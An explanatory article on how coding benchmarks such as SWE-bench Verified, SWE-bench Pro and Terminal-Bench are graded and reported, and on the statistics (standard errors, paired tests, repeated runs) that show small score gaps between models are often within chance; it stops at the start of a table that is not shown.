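# Why small gains on public coding benchmarks stop being informative

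## How a coding benchmark turns an agent's work into a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of checking the answers. AI laboratories run their systems on the same tasks and publish the percentage that each system gets right. SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench often come up when a laboratory launches a new model. The leading scores on these benchmarks often differ by only one or two percentage points. The meaning of such a small gap depends on how the scores are produced.

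Earlier benchmarks consisted of short, self-contained coding problems. HumanEval has 164 handwritten problems, most of which need only a few lines of code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead took its tasks from repairs that programmers had already made to widely used software. Most of the material came from GitHub, a website where each software project keeps its code and its history in a *repository*. A user who finds a bug writes an *issue* describing it. Someone with a fix submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve. Many pull requests also include new tests, short programs that run the code and check that it behaves as it should. An issue, a merged fix and its tests together make a task that a computer can grade.

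### One task from start to finish

One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checks usernames against a pattern of permitted characters. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that the check accepted names ending in a line break. The pattern ended with `$`, which in Python matches either the end of a text or the spot just before a final line break. Grosse proposed using the stricter `\Z` instead and called the change trivial.

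The project then fixed the bug by replacing `$` with `\Z` in two lines of one file. One line holds the pattern for names in unaccented English letters (ASCII), and the other holds the pattern for names in any alphabet. OpenAI reprinted the fix in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). This original human fix is the task's *reference solution*, which many sources call the "gold patch".

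The AI system under test receives only the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). It doesn't see the fix or the tests that came with it. It has to find the right file among thousands and edit it. Its answer is a *patch*, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

A program then grades the patch without any human judgement. In the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues set out, it takes these steps:

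1. Reset the repository to its state before the fix.
2. Switch on a software environment with the right version of Python and the right libraries, and install the project.
3. Add the tests from the original pull request.
4. Apply the system's patch. If the patch does not fit, try to repair its formatting and apply it again.
5. Run the test files and record which tests pass.

The program compares the results with two lists of tests, which the benchmark's makers compiled in advance by running the same tests without the reference solution and then with it. *Fail-to-pass* tests failed without the solution and passed with it, so they check whether a patch fixes the bug. *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both times, so they check whether a patch has broken anything else.

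Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's own test file, contains examples of both kinds. One test runs the ASCII check on several names it must accept, such as "glenn" and "jean-marc", and several it must reject, including one that ends with a line break. Another test does the same for the check that allows all alphabets. Both tests would fail on the old code, because the faulty pattern accepts the line break. Other tests in the file cover things like minimum password length, and a sound fix doesn't change their results.

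A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test result counts as a failure, and so does a patch that the program cannot apply. There is no partial credit, so a system that corrected only one of Django's two patterns would get the same zero as a system that did nothing. The patch does not have to match the merged fix word for word. Grosse had also suggested a different symbol for the start of the pattern, but the merged fix kept the old one. Either version would pass because the two symbols behave identically there.

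In the median SWE-bench task, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the patch fixes the issue, while 51 pass-to-pass tests check that existing behaviour still works. Programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes rather than to grade other people's solutions, and OpenAI later found that many of the tests reject correct work.

### Models, agents and leaderboards

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to open files or run programs. This software, called the *scaffold* (some sources say "harness"), passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, and determines when the work is over. The model and scaffold together form an *agent*.

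In the *SWE-bench Verified* set-up published by the research group Epoch AI, the scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, sees the result and chooses the next. The model can run commands in a terminal and has two tools for viewing and editing files. Epoch AI instructs it in the prompt not to alter the tests. Epoch AI also caps how much text the model can read and write on each task, blocks internet access, and deletes the repository's history from after the issue, which would contain the human fix. Other scaffolds are designed differently. For example, the widely used SWE-agent has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editing tool that checks the code for errors.

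In the first SWE-bench experiments, a search program picked out files that seemed relevant to the issue, and the model had to write its patch in one attempt without being able to run anything, so it was not an agent in this sense. The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

The score is the percentage of tasks that an agent solves. Unless a source states another rule, the agent submits one answer per task, and researchers call the result *pass@1*. Under this rule, some scaffolds still have a model write several candidate patches and then select one to submit, which costs more and usually scores higher. Brand and Denain prefer scores from a single run of the model, without this selection, because that is closer to what a user of a coding tool experiences.

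A *leaderboard* is a public table of scores. The official SWE-bench leaderboard has two views of the Verified tasks. The full list accepts any kind of system, including those that make several attempts and review them, so it ranks agents. The other view comes closer to ranking models because it runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives it only a command line. Even in this view, the maintainers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because the two versions read a model's commands differently.

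### The main benchmarks

**SWE-bench** (2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the about 11,400 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They ran each one's tests with and without the fix, and discarded pull requests whose code would not install or that had no test that failed before the fix and passed after it. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests called a function that the fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue.

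**SWE-bench Verified** (2024) is a selection of 500 of those tasks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers per task. The reviewers gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how badly the issue lacked necessary information and one for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or more from any reviewer excluded the task. The process removed 68.3% of the sample and left about 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many of the hardest of these as it could and chose the rest of the 500 at random. Most of the selected tasks are still small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. Nearly half of the 500 come from Django, as Brand and Denain point out, so familiarity with Django gives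 a model an advantage across much of the benchmark.

**SWE-bench Pro** (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has larger tasks and more varied code. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The team published 731 of them. Another 276 come from start-ups' private code, and the team publishes only scores for these. It holds back the remaining 858 to check later whether developers have tuned their systems to the public set. The team excluded trivial edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files. Human writers added a list of requirements to each issue and, where the tests depend on them, the exact names of functions and classes. This makes the grading fairer, but Deng and colleagues concede that it may also make the tasks more prescriptive than real work. At launch, the best agent solved 23.3% of the public tasks.

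Unlike the other three benchmarks, **Terminal-Bench** includes tasks that don't involve changing existing code. An agent works in a command line, the text window through which programmers control a computer, and the tests examine what it produces there. The Terminal-Bench team (2025) released a first version in May with 80 handmade tasks, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from its source code and fitting a curve to measurements of a light spectrum. Each task comes with written instructions, an isolated software environment, a solution that a human has checked, and a set of tests. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) announced a harder and more carefully checked version that November. Users had found problems in the first version. For example, one task was to download a YouTube video, and a correct solution could stop working overnight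 when YouTube changed its defences against bots. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), and the project has since moved on to Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### From points to tasks

Percentages hide how few tasks a small gap involves. On SWE-bench Verified one task is worth 0.2 points, so a lead of 2 points means ten more tasks solved out of 500. The exchange rate depends on the size of the benchmark:

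| Benchmark | Tasks | Points per task | Tasks in a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 0.04 | about 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.2 | 10 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | 0.14 | about 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 1.12 | about 2 |

In the first results Deng and colleagues published, GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 by 23.3% to 22.7% on the 731 public tasks, a difference of four tasks. On the 276 private tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 led by 17.8% to 14.9%, a difference of eight tasks.

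A score does not always cover every task in the benchmark. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 Verified tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. It reports that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and that Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 before moving to the full set with later models. Leaving out 16 tasks could shift a score by up to 3.2 points, if an agent solved every other task and none of those. The actual effect seems to be far smaller. Epoch AI calculated that the same omission would move GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

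Terminal-Bench scores are generally averages over several passes through the whole set of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page. With five passes through 89 tasks, one additional success adds 0.22 percentage points to the score, compared with 1.12 for a single pass. Repeated passes let the score move in smaller steps, but the benchmark still has only 89 different tasks.

The difference between two models' scores is also a net figure, so it doesn't show how many tasks only one of them solved. In one of the 2023 experiments, which gave each model the files that needed editing, Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and a smaller model, SWE-Llama 13b, solved 91, a difference of 19 tasks, or 0.8 percentage points. But Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved. Claude 2 alone solved about 70 tasks, and SWE-Llama alone solved about 50.

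A lead of a point or two may reflect a real difference in ability, but it can also come from chance, faulty tests, or answers that a model saw in training or found during the evaluation. It can also come from the agent's scaffold and computing resources. Leading systems otherwise solve the same tasks, so the lead may depend on the few tasks that still separate them.

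## What laboratories report when they launch a model

When an AI laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes an announcement with a table of benchmark scores for the new model, the laboratory's earlier models, and a few rivals. A longer document, called a model card or system card, describes the tests in more detail. In February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it said the benchmark had become a standard entry in these tables after its release in August 2024.

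### Reported scores over time

By then, progress on Verified had temporarily slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks out of 500, according to OpenAI figures that the website Useful Machines relays. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, lists two later scores from Anthropic, 88.6% for its Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for its Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. The top score thus rose another 14 points, about 70 tasks, after OpenAI had given up on the benchmark because of faulty tests and answers that models had seen in training.

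The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Deng and colleagues, who built the benchmark, measured the 23.3%, while the 80.3% matches a figure that Anthropic reported for its own model in June. Michels and colleagues point out that the best score in tests by Scale AI, the company that released Pro, was only about 59–61%, although Scale AI had not yet tested the June models. Part of the 57-point rise may therefore come from the change of tester.

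Scores on Pro also rose very unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 50.8%, according to Overchat AI. In December 2025, its successor GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reported as a record. A week later GPT-5.2-Codex took the record with 56.4%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February with 57%, then GPT-5.4 with 57.7% and GPT-5.5 with 58.6%. The five models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 span 3 points, or 22 tasks, and each step was worth roughly four to seven tasks. Anthropic's models then scored much higher, with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 80% for Fable 5.

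The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, re-ran GPT-5.4 on Pro using Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a score of 54.7%, compared with the 57.7% that OpenAI had reported. The 3-point gap between these two results for the same model is as large as the whole gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

### Launches from June to November 2026

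The table below shows gains, in points, at three launches. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the Fable 5.2 figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For Fable 5, the Claude scores come from Anthropic's system card, as reported by Agentpedia, and the GPT-5.5 score comes from The Decoder.

| Launch | Benchmark | Score | Against the laboratory's earlier model | Against the best rival listed |
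|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | SWE-bench Pro | 80.0% | +10.8 (Claude Opus 4.8) | +21.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | +20.6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | +2.1 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | +1.4 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | +0.3 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | +5.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | −0.2 (Claude Fable 5) |
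| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | +16.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) | +6.3 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | +13.6 (Claude Fable 5.1) | +4.4 (GPT-6 Astra) |

DeepSWE and FrontierSWE are newer benchmarks for coding agents. FrontierCode, from the software company Cognition, tests whether a model can solve difficult coding tasks while meeting the standards of a well-kept professional codebase.

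The size of a gain depends heavily on the benchmark, so a reader who sees only a small gain on one has little reason to expect a large gain on another. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.4 points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came within 0.3 points of Astra on DeepSWE but scored only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost 39 points behind. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.3-Codex gained less than a point on Pro over GPT-5.2-Codex, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0 the score rose from 64% to 77.3%, a figure reported in The Biggish's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex tops benchmarks, claims it helped build itself*.

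DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to the software company Vellum, so one task is worth about 0.9 points. Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is about a third of a task. Averaging several runs can produce a fraction like that, but OpenAI does not give the number of runs with its table. The "best rival" in a launch table is also only the best of those the laboratory chose to include. Vellum notes that Meta had a DeepSWE score of 75.4%, higher than any score OpenAI listed.

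OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17. It advertised that Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). A laboratory can thus present a half-point lead as a record, yet present a cheaper model that trails by half a point as nearly equal.

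### How quickly the benchmarks change

The benchmarks in these tables change almost as fast as the models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 model cards that seven laboratories published for their flagship models between 2024 and 2026. Only about a third of the agent results could be compared with a result for the same laboratory's previous flagship that used the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and scaffold.

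A model's score can change a lot between versions of the same benchmark. OpenAI reported 50.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 Main in September, and Anthropic reported 32.4% for the same model on FrontierCode 2.0 in November. The score fell because the test had changed. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 also grew, from 2.4 points on the old version to 10.4 on the new one. Laboratories partly solve this problem by running their older models on the new benchmark, as Anthropic did here. Readers can then compare models within one table, but they still can't combine several tables into a long record of progress.

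Dong and colleagues mention contamination among the many causes of the turnover and do not try to measure how much each contributes. A laboratory that drops a faulty benchmark also loses the comparison with its previous card, so a low share of comparable results doesn't necessarily indicate bad practice.

Dong and colleagues write that the last flagship card with a Verified score appeared in April 2026. That date seems to be about two months too early, unless they left Fable 5 out of their count of flagships. Fable 5 came out on June 9, and Agentpedia cites its system card for a score of 95.0% on Verified, averaged over five trials. Michels and colleagues also date that score to June, and add that Anthropic publishes a Verified score on release day while the other laboratories largely do not. The general trend still holds, since neither OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's table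 for Fable 5.2 includes Verified or Pro.

### What a launch table leaves out

Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on November 9. Its table covers two coding benchmarks, shown here as columns:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% (xhigh effort) | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% (medium effort) | 61.2% |
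| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% (xhigh effort) | 56.3% |

The table lists each benchmark's name and version, with scores to a tenth of a point. It omits the number of tasks, the number of runs, the margin of error and the scaffold. Anthropic refers readers to the system card for its methods. Without the number of tasks and runs, a reader cannot tell whether Opus 5.5's 2.7-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode is larger than chance would produce. On FrontierSWE, Astra leads by 3.2 points.

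The labels in brackets refer to *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. According to Anthropic's note, scores without a label come from each model's highest available effort. The labels therefore imply that Gemini 4 Carbon and both Fable models ran below their maximum on FrontierCode, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ran at theirs. Gemini scored 8 points below Fable 5.2, and part of that gap may come from a difference in settings.

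OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra instead gives the highest score that each model reached at any effort setting. The best of several results tends to be higher than a typical one, so this rule favours models that OpenAI tested at more settings. OpenAI also disclosed that on FrontierCode it gave Astra extra instructions to follow the project's conventions and produce "clean, mergeable code". It based them on similar instructions in its Codex product and says that it did not tune them for the test. But FrontierCode grades the quality that these instructions ask for, and OpenAI mentions no such instructions for the rival models. Astra scored 0.2 points below Claude Fable 5 with the instructions, and its score without them is unknown.

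Some reported scores include answers from more than one model. Fable 5.2's safeguards pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models, and Anthropic ran the Claude models in its table with their safeguards on unless it noted otherwise. The way a tester counts such cases can change a score by as much as a typical gap between leading models. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Fable 5's overall score fell from 75.14% to just over 74% when the testing company Vals AI counted the model's refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer. Testers can also leave such tasks out. OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead for GPT-6.2 Astra over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and noted that Fable's result excluded nine tasks that a fallback model had handled.

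Laboratories sometimes publish different scores for the same model. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests scientific work in a command line, OpenAI's September table gives GPT-6 Astra 64.6%, while Anthropic's November table gives it 68.1%. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra set a new high on the benchmark by scoring 9 points more than GPT-6 Astra. Adding 9 points to OpenAI's figure gives 73.6%, which is below the 74.6% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2. Of the two figures, only Anthropic's fits the claim, because adding 9 points to it gives 77.1%.

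Even the figures in a single table may change. Vellum's copy of OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 results lists 57.7% for Astra and 42.0% for Fable 5, while OpenAI's own page lists 57.9% and 44.5%. OpenAI seems to have revised the numbers, and the 2.5-point change for Fable 5 is larger than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1.

### Why shared benchmarks are still useful

An advantage of public benchmarks is that anyone with enough computing power can repeat the measurement. CAIS did so with Pro and got 51.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, close to the 51.6% that Anthropic had reported. It also published its version of the tasks and contributed repairs to the software that runs them. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurements on the "Internal Database Migration Tasks" in its coding table, where Astra scored 63.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.7%.

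Published scores also make models cheap to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI list identical scores for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. This suggests that laboratories reuse each other's published results instead of paying to run every rival's model. Customers can also compare models using these scores, without running any tests themselves.

Large changes also show up clearly. OpenAI says Verified gave a strong signal of progress in the period after its release, and errors in the tests could not plausibly explain the rise from Claude 2's 1.96% on the original SWE-bench in 2023 to the scores of 2026. A 3-point shortfall like the one CAIS found for GPT-5.4 would erase Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but leave most of Astra's 20.6-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol.

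## How much a score moves by chance

Chance can move a benchmark score by several points, for two reasons. A benchmark contains a limited set of tasks, and a different set of similar tasks might have suited an agent slightly better or worse. An agent's work also varies between attempts, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

How much each kind of chance matters depends on what the score is used for. The US standards agency NIST, in *New Report* (2026), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often mix up. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on exactly the tasks in the benchmark, so only the variation between attempts makes it uncertain. *Generalized accuracy* is how well the system would do on all tasks of that kind, so the choice of tasks adds uncertainty. Someone choosing a model to fix bugs in their own company's code cares about generalized accuracy.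 Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is weak.

### The margin of error of one score

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and the true score it estimates. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explained how to calculate it for language models by treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. Evaluators at the time usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead.

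The formula takes a few lines to derive. Count each solved task as 1 and each failed task as 0, and let *s* be the share of tasks solved. Each solved task then lies 1 − *s* above the average, and each failed task lies *s* below it. The average squared distance, called the *variance*, is

s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s)

Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*. Taking the square root turns it back into a distance:

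standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

For a score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, so the *95% confidence interval* extends 3.5 points either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

A difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If each system had been tested on its own random draw of 500 tasks, the two variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 5 points, the smallest gap that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

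The table below shows the margins the formula gives for an 80% score on Verified and for three scores from recent launches, assuming one attempt per task. Averaging several attempts makes the margins somewhat smaller.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score | Standard error | 95% interval | Gap needed between independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 77.3% | 4.4 | ±8.7 | 12.3 |
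| DeepSWE | 113 | 74.1% | 4.1 | ±8.1 | 11.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80.0% | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 5.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | 57.7% | 1.8 | ±3.6 | 5.1 |

On Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ by 3 points, which is less than the required 5.1. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 21.4 points, about four times the requirement.

The formula assumes the tasks are independent, which is doubtful for Verified because so many of its tasks come from Django. Miller shows how to correct for related tasks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

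### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Laboratories normally test rival systems on the same tasks. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores drop and the difference between them changes little. An evaluator can therefore get a more precise estimate of the difference by comparing the two systems task by task, in a *paired* comparison.

The standard method for pass-or-fail results is a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every task that both systems solve or both fail, and uses only the *discordant tasks*, which exactly one of them solves. As a reference case, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, use two systems that disagree on 54 of the 500 Verified tasks. Suppose that system A scores 80% and system B 78%, with results like these:

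| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 368 | 32 |
| **A fails** | 22 | 78 |

If the systems were equally good, each discordant task would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. Fifty-four tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least as uneven as 32 to 22, in either direction, about 22% of the time. This probability is the *p-value*. By convention, researchers call a difference *statistically significant* if the p-value is below 5%, so A's 2-point lead doesn't qualify.

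By Liu and colleagues' approximation, the lead, counted in tasks, must exceed 1.96 times the square root of the number of discordant tasks, which is 14.4 for 54 discordant tasks. The lead must be an even number with 54 discordant tasks, and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.08 for a lead of 14 and 0.04 for a lead of 16. So A needs a lead of 16 tasks, or 3.2 points, compared with 5 points for independent scores.

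The same 2-point lead can be significant when the systems disagree less often. If A and B disagreed on only 20 tasks and A solved 15 of them, the lead would still be 10 tasks, but the p-value would be 0.04. The smallest lead that can be significant is six tasks, or 1.2 points, and only if B solves nothing that A misses. Readers therefore can't tell from two published percentages whether a small lead is significant. They also need to know which tasks each system solved, which launch tables don't include.

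Without those details, a reader can use a rule of thumb from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across many benchmarks and model pairs, the standard error of a paired difference was about as large as that of one model's score. For scores near 80% on Verified, a lead should therefore be at least 3.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. Leading systems may need slightly less. Among the top thirty entries on the Verified leaderboard, neighbours had different results on a median of 61 tasks, which puts the threshold at about 3.1 points.

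### How many tasks a small gap requires

A benchmark that can only just detect a 5-point gap will often miss one. If the true gap is exactly 5 points, the measured gap will come out smaller about half the time. The probability of detecting a real difference is called *power*, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two independent scores near *s* and a true gap of *d*, the number of tasks per system is

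n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s(1 − s) / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. At a score of 75%, detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 7,350 tasks. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so a gap one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many tasks. Liu and colleagues estimate that detecting a gap of 0.2 points, which is one task on Verified, takes about 734,000 tasks.

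Pairing reduces these numbers. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formula for paired comparisons, which replaces 2*s*(1 − *s*) with the variance of the task-by-task differences. For the pair with the 32-to-22 split, the formula gives about 2,100 tasks, still four times the size of Verified.

Kotawala also checked the method on real data from five small open models and four question-answering benchmarks, which gave 40 comparisons. The paired formula required fewer questions than the independent one in every comparison, by a median factor of 2.15. All seven gaps of 2 points or less were too small to detect with 80% power on their benchmarks, while all 23 gaps above 5 points were large enough.

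Whether a small gap counts as statistically significant can depend on the version of the test. Two models differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark with 10,042 questions. One version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and the exact version gave 0.054, just over it. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would have taken about twice as many questions.

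### Sixty thousand attempts on SWE-bench Verified

The calculations so far treat all chance alike. To measure the variation between attempts separately, researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks many times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) did this on Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using three openly available models, two scaffolds and two *temperatures*. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next piece of text, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

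The table shows each set-up's average score and the standard deviation, which measures how far a single run typically lies from that average. DeepSWE-preview is a model, not the benchmark called DeepSWE.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
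| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A laboratory that tested this set-up once before and once after a change that had no effect could easily have reported a 3-point improvement.

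Scores still varied at temperature 0. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points, the figure given in the study's abstract, in three of the six set-ups and between 1.0 and 1.5 in the others. Tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on the hardware, can still change which piece of text comes out as most likely.

In an agent, one changed word can alter everything that follows, because the model's earlier text is part of its input at every step. On one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 matched for the first 93 pieces of text. One run then planned to search for a particular class, but it searched only a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. The other planned to check Django's source code, searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

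Agents solve many tasks on some attempts but not others. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. A different evaluation, *AgentLens* (2026), ran one mid-range model through 32 test scenarios five times. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and passed the other 16 only some of the time.

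The three models in the Verified study score well below today's leaders, whose results probably vary less. The variation between runs can't exceed the standard error from the formula above, because that error covers both kinds of chance. For a score of 95% on Verified, such as Claude Fable 5's, the limit is about 1 point.

### What repeated runs can fix

Averaging several runs reduces the effect of variation between attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. They calculate that, with this much variation, detecting a 2-point difference between agents with 80% power takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

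Repeating benchmark runs is expensive. The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), or roughly 430,000 per attempt. At that rate, comparing two agents over 9 runs each would take 9,000 attempts and nearly 4 billion tokens, while 36 runs each would take about 15 billion tokens. The researchers acknowledge that the cost is a problem for university groups, but argue that decisions based on bad measurements cost more in the long run.

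Even unlimited runs would not remove the uncertainty that comes from the selection of tasks. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the formula gives a total standard error of 2.2 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 1.1. Variation between runs made up about a quarter of the total variance, so removing all of it would narrow the confidence interval by about 14%.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found much the same on shorter programming problems. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 problems from the practice site LeetCode. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so repetition added little information about most of them. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. They also warn against counting five runs on 99 problems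 as 495 independent results. For generalized accuracy, that mistake made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been. They recommend two or three runs to measure the variation, and using the rest of the budget for new problems.

Wang is more optimistic about repetition after looking at differences between models instead of single scores. The same tasks tend to be hard for similar models, so a paired comparison cancels much of the uncertainty from task selection and leaves mostly the variation between attempts, which averaging can reduce. In one example on Verified, Wang compared two versions of a model that had started from the same point in training. The gap between them was 1.7 standard errors with a single prediction per task, just short of significance. Averaging over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5, far beyond what chance would plausibly produce. Repetition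 probably helps less with models from different laboratories, which have less in common.

Some evaluators calculate confidence intervals only from the variation between runs. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for this, because such an interval describes performance on those particular tasks and leaves out the uncertainty about how a model would perform on similar ones. The omission matters a great deal because the benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks.

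Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for repeated runs either. Miller advised against it in 2024 because it can change the score itself, and the later experiments support this. At temperature 0, the score of DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% and still varied just as much from run to run.

### Reporting the best result

Repeated runs can also make a score less accurate if a laboratory reports only the best one. Among five equally good runs, the best lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that adds 1.7 points, or almost nine tasks on Verified, without any improvement in the agent. The advantage grows with the number of runs:

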